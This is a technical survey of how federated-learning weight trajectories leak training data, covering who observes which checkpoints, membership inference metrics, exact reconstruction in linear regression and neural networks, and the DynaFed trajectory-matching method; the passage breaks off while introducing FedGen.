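# Reconstructing or synthesising training data from the sequence of model weights

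## What federated training exchanges and who can see it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, such as phones, hospitals or banks. These holders, called clients, download the model from a central server, train it on their own data and send the changed model back. The server averages the models it receives and sends out the average for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for tasks like predicting the next word on a phone keyboard, where the training data is everything a person types, including passwords.

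The messages stay on the phone, which sends out only a set of weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Because the data determined how those weights changed, anyone who has the weights from before and after training has some evidence about the data. McMahan and colleagues already noted that the amount of information in this change, called an update, varies a great deal. An update can never contain more information than the raw data behind it, and it usually contains much less. But if a model's input is just a list of which words occur in a text, the update changes only the entries for those words, so anyone who reads it can tell exactly which words the user typed.

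### From data to weights

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ(w), gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and the gradient comes from a small batch of examples.

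FedAvg, the standard federated method, builds on this. At round t the server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current global model wₜ. Client k, which has nₖ examples, takes several steps on its own data and returns new weights uₖ. The server then computes

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) uₖ

where n is the total number of examples that the participating clients hold, so a client with twice the data counts double. Repeating this produces a weight trajectory w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, and each saved copy along it is a checkpoint.

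If every client takes exactly one gradient step on all its data, the average of their models equals one gradient step on the pooled data, and wₜ − wₜ₊₁ is the learning rate times the pooled gradient. Someone with two successive global models can then recover that gradient by subtracting the later model from the earlier one and dividing by the learning rate.

Clients normally take many more steps than that, because communication is expensive and computation on a phone is cheap. Twenty passes over 600 examples in batches of 50, a setting from one of the 2016 experiments, make 240 steps. Call the client's weights along the way v₀, v₁, …, vₛ. Adding up the steps gives

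v₀ − vₛ = η [∇ℓ(v₀) + ∇ℓ(v₁) + … + ∇ℓ(vₛ₋₁)]

The update is still the learning rate times a sum of gradients, but each gradient is computed at a different set of weights, and the client sends only the last set. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) measured how closely a single gradient can match the direction of the whole update. The test used the client's private images and the entire hidden path of its weights to find the point on that path whose gradient matched best. Even there, the mismatch (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two) was 0.024 after 100 steps and 0.045 after 250. Treating an update as one big gradient is therefore a decent approximation that gets worse as local training gets longer, and a real attacker would also have to guess where the best point lies.

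Sending an update accumulated over several local steps, instead of a single gradient, doesn't always make the training data safer. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct images from updates, describes accumulated updates as more challenging to attack than single gradients, but one of its attacks kept improving as clients took more local steps.

Averaging over clients hides more, because infinitely many combinations of client updates have the same average. Adaptive optimisers also make the gradient harder to recover, because they rescale it before applying it. AdamW, a widely used one, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (Ding, 2026) shows that if the learning rate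 η and shrinkage rate λ are known, two consecutive checkpoints give the rescaled direction exactly, as (wₜ − wₜ₊₁)/η − λwₜ. Recovering the raw gradient from this direction requires the optimiser's running averages, which developers usually leave out when they publish checkpoints.

### Who holds which part of the sequence

How much of this is a practical problem depends on who observes the training run. The four observers that matter most have quite different records of it.

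| Observer | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Server that receives each client's upload | Every global model, plus the weights each client returned in each round | The steps inside each client's training |
| Server that receives only aggregates | Every global model | The split of each round's change among the clients |
| Participating client | The global models from rounds it joined, plus its own data and uploads | The rounds it missed, and the split among the other clients |
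| Outsider | Whatever checkpoints the developer publishes, often only the final one | Most of the trajectory and the optimiser's running averages |

The server in the top row is in the strongest position, because it has the weights from before and after each client's local training and can attribute the difference to one person or hospital. Secure aggregation, a form of cryptography that reveals only the sum of the uploads, moves the server down a row. The server then learns less, but *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) notes that aggregated updates can still encode an individual's data unless training also uses differential privacy, which limits any one person's influence on the result, usually by adding noise.

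A participating client's record of global models has gaps. *DYNAFED* (Pi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simulated 80 clients over 200 rounds, with a random 40% taking part in each round. One of those clients would receive about 80 global models, but it would receive both models in only about 16% of successive pairs. When it has both and knows how the server weighted the average, it can subtract its own contribution from the change between them. If only two clients took part, the remainder is the other client's update.

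These positions are less distinct than they look in a table. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, adds the engineers who commission a model and who may collect sequences of checkpoints from several training runs with different settings. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), asks organisations to assess separately the risks of someone observing gradients, a single client's update, and the model's changes over time. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), warns against assuming that the exchanged data or the finished models are anonymous.

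In some federated systems, weights are no longer the only thing that leaves the device. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the system Google now uses for its Android keyboard. Phones upload the training data itself in encrypted form, and only approved programs running inside protected server hardware can decrypt it. Google's engineers receive the results those programs release. In an example from the paper, a run of 1,000 rounds releases a checkpoint every ten rounds, so the operator has roughly what an outsider with published checkpoints would have. The 2019 survey had argued against sending raw examples to such hardware, because gradients would reveal less if the hardware's security failed. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known limitations, but their design also lets outside auditors inspect the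 programs, which the old design did not.

### Examples, membership and distribution

Attacks also differ in what the observer is trying to learn. The most intrusive result is example-level recovery, a close copy of a particular training example such as one client's photograph. Membership inference reveals less, because the attacker already has the photograph or medical record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. That can still be damaging if everyone in the data has the same disease. Distribution-level recovery reveals which classes the dataset contains and in what proportions, or produces a set of artificial examples that can stand in for it. This can be sensitive too. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) mentions a classifier trained on bitcoin logs from which an attacker could tell whether the machines that produced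 the logs had a particular security patch.

Success at one of these doesn't imply success at the others, as synthetic data shows most clearly. Take a model with a single weight that learns the average age of three people, aged 31, 47 and 72, by minimising the squared error. Its gradient depends on the ages only through their mean, which is 50. A synthetic dataset of one person aged 50 therefore produces the same training path, although nobody in the real data is 50. The same is approximately true of larger models. Pi and colleagues used trajectory matching, optimising a small set of synthetic images so that training on them would retrace the global model's recorded path. The images were unrecognisable but still made the federated model considerably more accurate.

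They take the lack of recognisable content as a sign that clients' privacy is intact. This is weak evidence, because a synthetic example that looks nothing like a real one can still reveal it, depending on what else the observer knows. With the three ages, someone who already knows two of them, and knows that there are three people, can compute the third from the synthetic record (150 − 31 − 47 = 72).

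### Measuring membership inference

Researchers mostly test privacy by measuring whether an attacker can tell if an example was in the training set, because this is a yes-or-no question whose answer they can check. Carlini and colleagues define the test as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must say which it was.

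The share of correct answers is a poor measure of a membership inference attack. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses blindly about the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but the first is a serious breach for a few people, while the second is useless. A simple method that flags examples with low loss reached 60% accuracy against an image classifier, yet it identified no members when researchers allowed it only one false accusation per thousand non-members.

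Most papers now use that allowance to measure attacks, reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a 0.1% false-positive rate (FPR). Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags only 10 non-members as members. If 400 members also pass the threshold, the TPR at 0.1% FPR is 4%. Blind guessing at the same FPR would identify about 10 members.

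In this test 400 of the 410 accusations are right. The picture changes when members are rare. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, calculate the share of correct accusations as

π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where π is the proportion of members in the population. If the 10,000 members are 1% of a million people, the same attack makes 990 false accusations alongside its 400 correct ones, and fewer than three in ten are right.

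Their experiments also show how much the score depends on how well the developer trained the model. Against a standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a leading attack had a TPR of 10.3% at 0.1% FPR. This fell to 2.7% when they took ordinary precautions against overfitting, and to 0.5% when they also started from a pretrained model. The risk to an individual example can be much higher than the average, though. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Aerni and colleagues in which the average rate was 4% but the rate for one example was 99.9%.

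Those attackers could only query a finished model, but every observer inside a federation has more access than that. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *United We Defend* that attacks which follow an example's loss across successive checkpoints are much stronger than attacks on one snapshot. In their experiments, the gap in loss between members and non-members widened markedly after about 60 rounds. Federated training also makes non-members harder to define, because an example missing from the target client's data may belong to another client. When clients hold similar data, these examples are harder to tell apart from the target's own because other clients train the shared model on them.

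### Uneven clients

Clients rarely hold similar data. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) studies this by splitting CIFAR-10 among 100 simulated clients with 500 images each. Each client's mix of classes is drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions. A parameter, α, controls how uneven the split is. With a very large α every client has the same mix, and as α approaches zero each client has images of only one class.

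FedAvg works worse at smaller α, because each client pulls the model towards its own classes and the averaged model may fit no client's data well. In Pi and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.7% at α = 0.16, 51.2% at 0.04 and 39.3% at 0.01. There is no agreed α at which a split counts as severe, which makes results at different α hard to compare. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), for example, uses the word for α = 0.5, fifty times the smallest value above.

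Unevenness can make some inferences easier and others harder. A client whose images all belong to one class probably reveals that class, since attackers can often read labels off the update to the model's last layer. Reconstructing the images themselves may get harder. Ghosh and Bhattacharya compared three reconstruction attacks and found that all of them produced worse results as the number of classes in a client's batch fell from 100 to 10. Even when the global model classifies badly, the data of all participating clients jointly shapes how it changes from round to round, and a server can record those changes without access to individual uploads.

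## When successive weights determine the data: linear regression and neural networks

For linear regression, a little algebra gives an exact account of what a recorded sequence of weights determines about the data. The model predicts a target by multiplying each of the d features of an example by a weight and adding up the results. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training examples, and let the vector y hold their targets. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error, using all the data at every step, then follows

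wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η(A wₜ − b), where A = XᵀX/n and b = Xᵀy/n

A holds the average product of every pair of features, and b holds the average product of each feature with the target. Training depends on the data only through these averages, so any two datasets with the same A and b produce the same weights at every step from the same initial weights. No one can therefore learn more about the data than A and b from the trajectory alone.

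### Recovering the averages

Write δₜ = wₜ₊₁ − wₜ for the change at step t. Subtracting one update from the next cancels b and leaves

δₜ₊₁ = M δₜ, where M = I − ηA

and I is the identity matrix. The same matrix M turns every change into the next one. To pin down a d × d matrix, it is enough to see what it does to d linearly independent vectors, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. A run of d + 2 checkpoints contains d + 1 changes. Put the first d changes side by side as the columns of a matrix D₀, and the last d as the columns of D₁. Then D₁ = M D₀, and if the columns of D₀ are linearly independent,

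M = D₁D₀⁻¹, A = (I − M)/η, b = A w₀ + δ₀/η

With one fewer checkpoint, one number in A would remain undetermined. An observer who doesn't know the learning rate η can find only ηA and ηb, but can still compute A⁻¹b, the solution that training approaches, because η cancels.

Suppose a model with one feature and no intercept is trained on the three points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), with η = 0.1 and w₀ = 0. Then A = (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 14/3 and b = (2 + 6 + 15)/3 = 23/3, and the first two steps give w₁ ≈ 0.767 and w₂ ≈ 1.176. We can recover A and b from these weights, which change by 0.767 and then 0.409. The second change divided by the first is 0.533, which equals 1 − 0.1A, so A = 14/3. The first change equals 0.1b because w₀ = 0, so b = 23/3.

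The same inversion works for any system that evolves by a fixed matrix, and *Identifiability and Asymptotics in Learning Homogeneous Linear ODE Systems from Discrete Observations* (2022) uses it for linear differential equations. It fails if all the changes stay inside a smaller subspace. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) shows that a single trajectory leaves the matrix undetermined exactly when it starts in a proper invariant subspace, a smaller space that the matrix maps into itself. A random starting point almost never lies in a given one, but starting close to one makes the matrix hard to recover in practice. If A has eigenvalues 1 and 1.01, η is 0.1, and the first change has equal parts along both eigenvectors, the second change points within about 0.03 degrees of the first, and slight rounding of the saved weights ruins the calculation.

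### Many datasets with one trajectory

A and b do not determine the examples. If Q is an n × n rotation matrix, QX and Qy have the same A and b as X and y, because QᵀQ = I. Such a rotation replaces every example with a linear combination of several. For the three points above, one rotation keeps the inputs 1, 2 and 3 and changes only their targets. A single artificial point with x² = 14/3 and xy = 23/3 also gives the same A and b.

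| Dataset | A | b | Loss at the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 5) | 14/3 | 23/3 | 0.036 |
| (1, 5/3), (2, 11/3), (3, 14/3) | 14/3 | 23/3 | 0.036 |
| (2.160, 3.549) | 14/3 | 23/3 | 0 |

All three datasets produce exactly the same weights at every training step. With d features, d artificial examples are always enough to reproduce the weights, however many real examples there were. This is the ideal case of dataset distillation, which seeks a small synthetic dataset that trains a model almost as the real one would. Recording the training loss as well would rule out the single point, which the model fits perfectly, but not the rotated dataset, because rotation leaves the loss unchanged at every w.

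As in the example of the three ages, outside knowledge can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the observer knows that there were three points with positive whole-number coordinates and that the loss at w₀ = 0 was 19/3. The squares of the inputs add up to 14, so the inputs must be 1, 2 and 3. The loss implies that the squares of the targets add up to 38, so the targets must be either 2, 3 and 5 or 1, 1 and 6. Only the pairing in the original data gives Σxy = 23, so the observer can recover every example.

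A and b can also be sensitive on their own. If a feature is 1 for people with a diagnosis and 0 for everyone else, its entry on the diagonal of A is the exact proportion with the diagnosis. An observer who knows n and sees one training run before a patient joins and one after can compute (n + 1)A′ − nA, which is xxᵀ for the new patient and gives the whole record up to a sign.

### Smaller batches and several clients

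The averages hide individual examples only because each step uses all of them. A step on a single example changes the weights by −η(xᵀw − y)x, which reveals the direction of x. Many regression models also have an intercept, equivalent to a feature that always equals 1, which lets us recover both x and y exactly. Suppose the slope and intercept both start at 0 and one step with η = 0.1 moves them to 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing the slope's change by the intercept's gives x = 2, and dividing the intercept's change by η gives y = 3.

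Local training in a federation has a different effect. A client that takes K full-batch steps from the global model w returns

u = Mᴷw + (I − Mᴷ)w*

where w* = A⁻¹b is the model it would reach by training alone. Driouich, Neglia and colleagues (2022), in *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses*, prove that d + 1 observed exchanges with one client are enough to recover w*, whatever K is. They also show that the number of exchanges has to grow in proportion to d. More local steps therefore don't protect this client's solution. An observer who knows η and K can usually take the K-th root of Mᴷ and recover A too.

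If the client uses random batches, the bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of exchanges, so halving the bound takes four times as many exchanges. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) acknowledges a weakness in the proof, which assumes that the models the client receives are independent of the client's earlier random gradients, although those gradients helped to produce them. An attacker who can alter the models on their way to the client can make this assumption true.

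A server that sees only aggregates faces a harder problem. If the same clients take part in every round, with weights pₖ = nₖ/n, the global model follows

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ pₖ[Mₖᴷwₜ + (I − Mₖᴷ)wₖ*]

and the trajectory can determine, at best, the average matrix power Σₖ pₖMₖᴷ and the constant term. With K = 1 the average is I − ηA for the pooled data. With more steps it generally isn't enough to recover the pooled A. Take one feature, two equally large clients, two local steps and η = 0.1. If the clients have A = 3 and A = 9, their factors Mₖ² are 0.49 and 0.01, with an average of 0.25. If both have A = 5, both factors are 0.25. As long as every client has the same best slope w*, the two federations produce identical global models in every round, yet their pooled A is 6 in one case and 5 in the other.

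Unequal clients can also pull the model towards a different solution. If the client with A = 3 has a best slope of 0 and the client with A = 9 has a best slope of 1, pooled training would end at 0.75, but the averaged model settles at 0.66. For quadratic losses, *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (2020) describes such training as gradient descent on a surrogate loss, in which each client's number of steps and learning rate distort its contribution. *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (2021) shows that the surrogate approaches the true loss as the clients' learning rate goes to zero or the number of local steps goes to one. An observer who treats the trajectory as ordinary training recovers the averages of this surrogate rather than those of the data. Sampling different clients in each round makes recovery harder,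 because no single matrix then applies to the whole sequence.

### Reconstruction from a trained network

A neural network applies nonlinear functions to its inputs, so its gradients depend on more than the average products of pairs of features. This can remove the ambiguity of linear regression. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* proves that a single gradient, taken at a network with random weights, can determine every example in the batch. According to *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025), the proof applies only to networks with far more than d² parameters and batches no larger than the order of d^(1/4), where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so d^(1/4) is about 7.

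An observer may have only the finished model. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, were the first to recover many actual training images from a classifier's final weights. They relied on a theorem about certain networks that continue training long after they classify every example correctly. The weights θ keep growing, but their direction settles so that, after rescaling,

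θ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here Φ is the network's output, yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1) and each λᵢ is zero or positive. λᵢ is above zero only for examples on the margin, which are those the network classifies least decisively. The attack starts from random candidate images and adjusts them and their λᵢ until the two sides of the equation are as close to equal as possible.

Haim and colleagues trained networks on 500 images for a million passes. The networks had about 4 million weights, while the 500 CIFAR-10 training images contained 1.5 million pixel values. The attack reconstructed dozens of images, nearly all of them on the margin, and did worse as the training set grew. The researchers picked the best reconstructions from 100 runs of 1,000 candidates each by comparing them with the real images. An attacker without those images would need another way to tell good reconstructions from failures.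 Haim and colleagues also couldn't explain why the search ended at real images when nothing guaranteed a unique solution.

*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the answer for two-layer networks. If the neurons are linear, the equation fixes only one weighted sum of the examples. If each neuron squares its input, the equation fixes a weighted matrix of products of features, much like A in regression, but no individual example. If the neurons raise their input to the third power or higher, the equation can determine every example on the margin. However, the proof for cubic neurons requires at least d(d + 1)/2 of them, about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 images, and the examples must be linearly independent and of unit length.

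### How large the model has to be

Iurada and colleagues study a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer. Only the p weights of the second layer are trained, so this is linear regression on the p features φ(x) that the first layer computes from an input x. The trajectory still determines only averages of these features. But φ is nonlinear, so a rotation that mixes the feature vectors of several images usually gives vectors that no image could produce. With enough features, the only sets of inputs that fit the trajectory are close to the real one.

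Enough parameters means well above dn, the number of values in the dataset. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, fitting the labels takes about 100 parameters, whereas reconstruction becomes possible at around 307,200. At ten times that number, the recovered images looked almost the same as the originals, although with some random seeds a few came out as photographic negatives. This happens because ReLU, the activation function in those experiments, leaves the sign of an image undetermined. Adding a different function to ReLU fixed the problem.

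The theorem of Iurada and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows the whole span of the feature vectors φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), which is the set of all their linear combinations. Their attack uses only the final weights, a single vector in that span, and they leave open whether this always suffices. A recorded trajectory could, in principle, supply the whole span. Under full-batch training, every weight change is a combination of the n feature vectors, so n linearly independent changes, from n + 1 checkpoints, give the entire span. The observer could then test any photograph by checking whether its features lie in the span, since the proof excludes inputs that are far from every training example. Nearly parallel weight changes would cause the same numerical problems as in ordinary regression.

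The attack also worked on networks in which all the layers were trained, given the last layer's initial weights. In one test it recovered 100 CIFAR-10 images from a two-layer network whose last layer had about 1.2 million weights. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of the difference between initial and final weights. Each row of the first layer changes by a combination of the training inputs, so these changes show which subspace the data occupy. Restricting the search to this subspace gave better reconstructions on synthetic data and CIFAR-10.

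They also prove that the fixed-first-layer attack recovers an approximation of every example at a finite width. Their bound on this width grows at least as fast as n⁴d, far above the dn at which the experiments succeeded, so it has little bearing on realistic models. If the data lie in an r-dimensional subspace, r replaces d in the bound.

### When the final weights are ambiguous

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that Haim and colleagues' equation has infinitely many solutions if the attacker knows nothing else about the data. For inputs that activate the same ReLU neurons, the gradient in the equation is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Two such examples with the same label therefore contribute exactly as much as a suitable weighted average of them, so an attacker can't tell the pair from the average. Likewise, two examples on either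 side of a single example can replace it. If the training examples don't span the whole input space, some of the alternative datasets are arbitrarily far from the real one.

They then tested whether an attack would end up at these false solutions. They trained a network on 500 points on a sphere and started the attack at various distances from the centre. All the runs satisfied the equation about equally well, but those that started at the wrong distance ended much further from the real data. On CIFAR-10, adding 5 to every pixel value before training made the attack fail completely. They suggest a secret shift of this kind as a defence, but note that an attacker might be able to infer it from the model.

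Haim and colleagues got better images from networks that had trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues conclude that such networks are less vulnerable. Both can be right, because Haim and colleagues' attacker knew the range of valid pixel values. Longer training makes the equation more accurate but also lets false solutions lie further from the data, so it helps an attacker who can rule those solutions out and hinders one who can't. Even modest knowledge of the data helps a great deal. If every example has the same known length, as Iurada and colleagues assume, a single merge or split is impossible, because the average of two different points on a sphere lies inside it. A secret shift is therefore weak protection for photographs, whose format is well known, but might protect measurements in unfamiliar units better.

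### What more checkpoints add

In linear regression, exact checkpoints after the first d + 2 add no information, because the observer can already compute them. Networks have no comparable stopping point. Iurada and colleagues suspect that nobody can recover a whole dataset from a network with far fewer than dn parameters, because its p parameters, stored at fixed precision, can't hold the dn numbers in the dataset. A trajectory contains p numbers for every checkpoint, so this argument doesn't rule out recovery from a long trajectory, but it also doesn't show that the extra numbers are informative.

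For some deep networks, the initial and final weights are enough to reconstruct training data. In *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat training as a function from the dataset and initial weights to the final weights, and try to invert it by simulating the run. They recovered most of the training samples of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, which earlier methods had failed to do. With intermediate checkpoints, an attacker could compare the simulation with the real run along the way, as trajectory matching does, instead of only at the end.

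However, even a complete record of checkpoints can leave the loss function ambiguous. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, construct two smooth losses over a pair of weights (x, y) that give identical checkpoints, and identical gradients and loss values at each of them. With step size h, the first loss is

L(x, y) = ½(1 + x)² + ½(2 − h)(1 + y)²

When training starts from (0, 0), every checkpoint lies on the curve y = x² + 2x. The second loss adds a small multiple of (y − x² − 2x)² near the curve. This term and its gradient are zero everywhere on the curve, so both losses produce the same checkpoints. Repeating the training with smaller steps takes the weights slightly off the curve. With h = 0.1, for example, a step of half the size lands at (−0.05, −0.095), and from there the two losses lead to different weights. The final weights differ by an amount of order h³, and no method that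 uses only the checkpoints can reliably predict which end point is right.

Wang and colleagues asked whether saved checkpoints can be used to predict how a model would have turned out under another learning-rate schedule. They constructed their losses mathematically and don't show that two realistic datasets would produce them. Still, the example gives reason to doubt that enough checkpoints determine the loss, and through it the data. The d + 2 rule depends on knowing in advance that the loss is quadratic. With that knowledge, Wang and colleagues' method predicts the other schedule's end point exactly.

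Indirect evidence also suggests that later checkpoints often repeat earlier ones. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) split recorded weight changes into separate directions and measured how much each contributed to changes in the network's output. In small networks that learned a sine curve, ten directions reproduced 99.8% of the variation in the accumulated output change. Small language models that copied a token used the equivalent of about 4 directions, while those that memorised random labels used about 13, which suggests that storing individual examples takes more directions than learning a simple rule.

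This measures the network's behaviour, not what an attacker could recover, and a direction with little effect on the output might still identify one person's record. Moving along the same direction also had different effects at different points in training, so a later checkpoint can carry new information even when the weights move in a direction they have moved in before. A short early part of the weight sequence may be enough for synthetic data that only has to be useful for training. Pi and colleagues, for example, built DYNAFED's images from the first 20 rounds.

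## DynaFed: a dataset synthesised from the first 20 rounds

DynaFed turns the first 20 global models of a federated training run into 150 artificial images, which the server uses to correct the global model in every later round. Pi and colleagues designed it for clients with very uneven data, where plain averaging works badly. The method adapts trajectory matching, which Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* for data held in one place.

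### Trajectory matching on ordinary data

Some earlier distillation methods matched a single training step on the synthetic data to a single step on the real data, and small errors built up when a network trained on the synthetic data for many steps. Others optimised the synthetic data through an entire training run, which took a lot of memory and was often unstable. Cazenavette and colleagues match training segments of intermediate length.

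They first train 200 networks on the real images, each from different random weights, and save the weights after every epoch (one pass over the data). The distillation then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the runs and a checkpoint wₜ from it at random. The target wₜ₊ₛ is the checkpoint two or three epochs later.
2. Start a network at wₜ and train it on the synthetic images for a fixed number of steps, between 20 and 80 in the CIFAR experiments. Call the resulting weights ŵ.
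3. Compute the mismatch ‖ŵ − wₜ₊ₛ‖² / ‖wₜ − wₜ₊ₛ‖².
4. Adjust the pixels of the synthetic images, and the learning rate used in step 2, to reduce the mismatch.

The denominator is the squared distance the real run covered. The mismatch is therefore 0 if the network reaches the target exactly and 1 if it doesn't move at all. Without the division, late segments would contribute almost nothing, because the weights hardly move by then.

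Step 4 requires differentiating through training. Each training step on the synthetic images computes a gradient from their pixels, so the final weights ŵ depend on every pixel. Applying the chain rule backwards through all the steps gives the rate at which the mismatch changes with each pixel. This requires keeping the whole inner training run in memory, and the largest experiment used 144 GB across six graphics cards.

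In the regression on (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5) with η = 0.1, the real data took the weight from 0 to 0.767 and then to 1.176. Suppose the synthetic dataset is one point (1, y), and y starts at 1. Two steps from 0 take the weight to 0.19y, which is 0.19, so the mismatch with 1.176 is 0.70. Increasing y reduces the mismatch, which reaches zero at y ≈ 6.19.

However, (1, 6.19) is a poor substitute for the real data. If training starts at 0.767, two steps on this point lead to 1.80, while two steps on the real data lead to 1.39. This is why the method samples many starting points. Matching segments from both 0 and 0.767 rules out (1, 6.19), but not (2.160, 3.549), the single point that reproduces the entire path.

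On CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch on ten synthetic images per class reached 65.3% accuracy, compared with 26.0% for ten randomly chosen real images per class and 84.8% for all 50,000 training images. The synthetic images worked best on the kind of network that produced them. A ResNet trained on a similar set reached 46.4%.

### From 200 runs to one

A federated server can't record 200 runs, because all the clients would have to train again for each one. It has only one run, in which each checkpoint is an average over a different random selection of clients. Having only one run is a handicap. When Cazenavette and colleagues varied the number of recorded runs on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy improved most between 1 run and 20.

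The server also has no real images to start from, whereas Cazenavette and colleagues normally initialised each synthetic image as a copy of a real one. This difference mattered less, since starting from random noise lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 22.9% with one image per class on CIFAR-100.

DynaFed begins with 20 rounds of ordinary FedAvg, during which the server saves every global model. In each round, 40% of the clients take part and each makes one pass over its own data, so the 20 rounds amount to about eight passes over the whole dataset.

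The server then creates 150 images of random noise, each with a label that gives equal probability to every class. In each of 1,000 iterations, the server picks a saved model at random and trains it on the synthetic images for a number of steps. It compares the result with an average of the global model from five rounds later and two others from the rounds in between. It then differentiates back through the training steps, as Cazenavette and colleagues do, and adjusts both the images and their labels. A finished label can spread its probability over several classes. The synthesis takes about an hour on one consumer graphics card.

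From then on, the server averages the clients' models as usual and briefly trains the averaged model on the 150 images before sending it back to the clients. It never changes the images again.

Pi and colleagues use only early rounds because recording more delays the benefit and requires more communication, and because the weights change too little in late rounds to be informative. In their tests, 10 recorded rounds worked about as well as 25. The choice also agrees with findings from ordinary distillation, where *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) found that the early part of a trajectory suits small synthetic sets, while larger sets benefit from the late part and tend to get worse if they match the early part. This may be why DynaFed gained little from increasing the number of images from 150 to 500.

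### Accuracy with very uneven clients

Pi and colleagues simulated 80 clients over 200 rounds with a three-layer convolutional network. The table gives accuracy averaged over the last five rounds at α = 0.01, the most uneven split they tried. FashionMNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and CINIC-10 adds downsampled ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10. In FedMix, clients share blends of their examples, which can leak private data.

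| Method | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.50% | 39.30% | 31.60% | 16.54% |
| FedGen | 75.59% | 40.19% | 32.59% | 16.51% |
| FedMix | 81.34% | 50.48% | 37.15% | 23.54% |
| DynaFed | 87.52% | 65.53% | 48.04% | 30.14% |

DynaFed's advantage over FedAvg shrinks as clients' data become more alike. On CIFAR-10 it improved accuracy by 26 percentage points at α = 0.01, 19 points at 0.04 and 5 points at 0.16. So it mainly recovers accuracy that averaging loses when data are uneven. It doesn't recover all of it, since a similar network reached the 84.8% above when Cazenavette and colleagues trained it on the pooled images.

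DynaFed also outperformed FedAvg in several variations of the experiment. When clients made ten passes over their data in each of 50 rounds, DynaFed reached 59.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against FedAvg's 29.93%. When only 20% of clients took part in each round, the figures were 62.53% and 33.62%. All these results come from Pi and colleagues' own experiments. The next section covers a 2026 retest.

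DynaFed was also much faster, first reaching 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 22.3 rounds on average, compared with 132.0 for FedAvg. FedAvg's accuracy fluctuated so much between rounds that it could reach 45% and still average 39.30% at the end. DynaFed used its first 20 rounds to record the trajectory, so nearly all of the improvement came in the two or three rounds after synthesis.

The first 20 rounds of DynaFed are just FedAvg, so the recorded models were probably all well below 45%. After only two or three rounds with the synthetic images, the global model was better than every model used to make them.

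A likely explanation is that the average leans towards different classes in each round, depending on which clients took part. These swings partly cancel over five rounds, leaving the direction in which the data of all the clients moves the model. A method that uses a single checkpoint cannot separate the two. This is a hypothesis, and the comparison with FedGen is the closest thing to a test of it.

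### How much the trajectory adds

FedGen makes artificial data from the current global model, without using the model's earlier weights. The server trains a small generator that takes a class label and produces a feature embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes internally from an image. The server then sends the generator to the clients, which use it to keep their local training from drifting too far.

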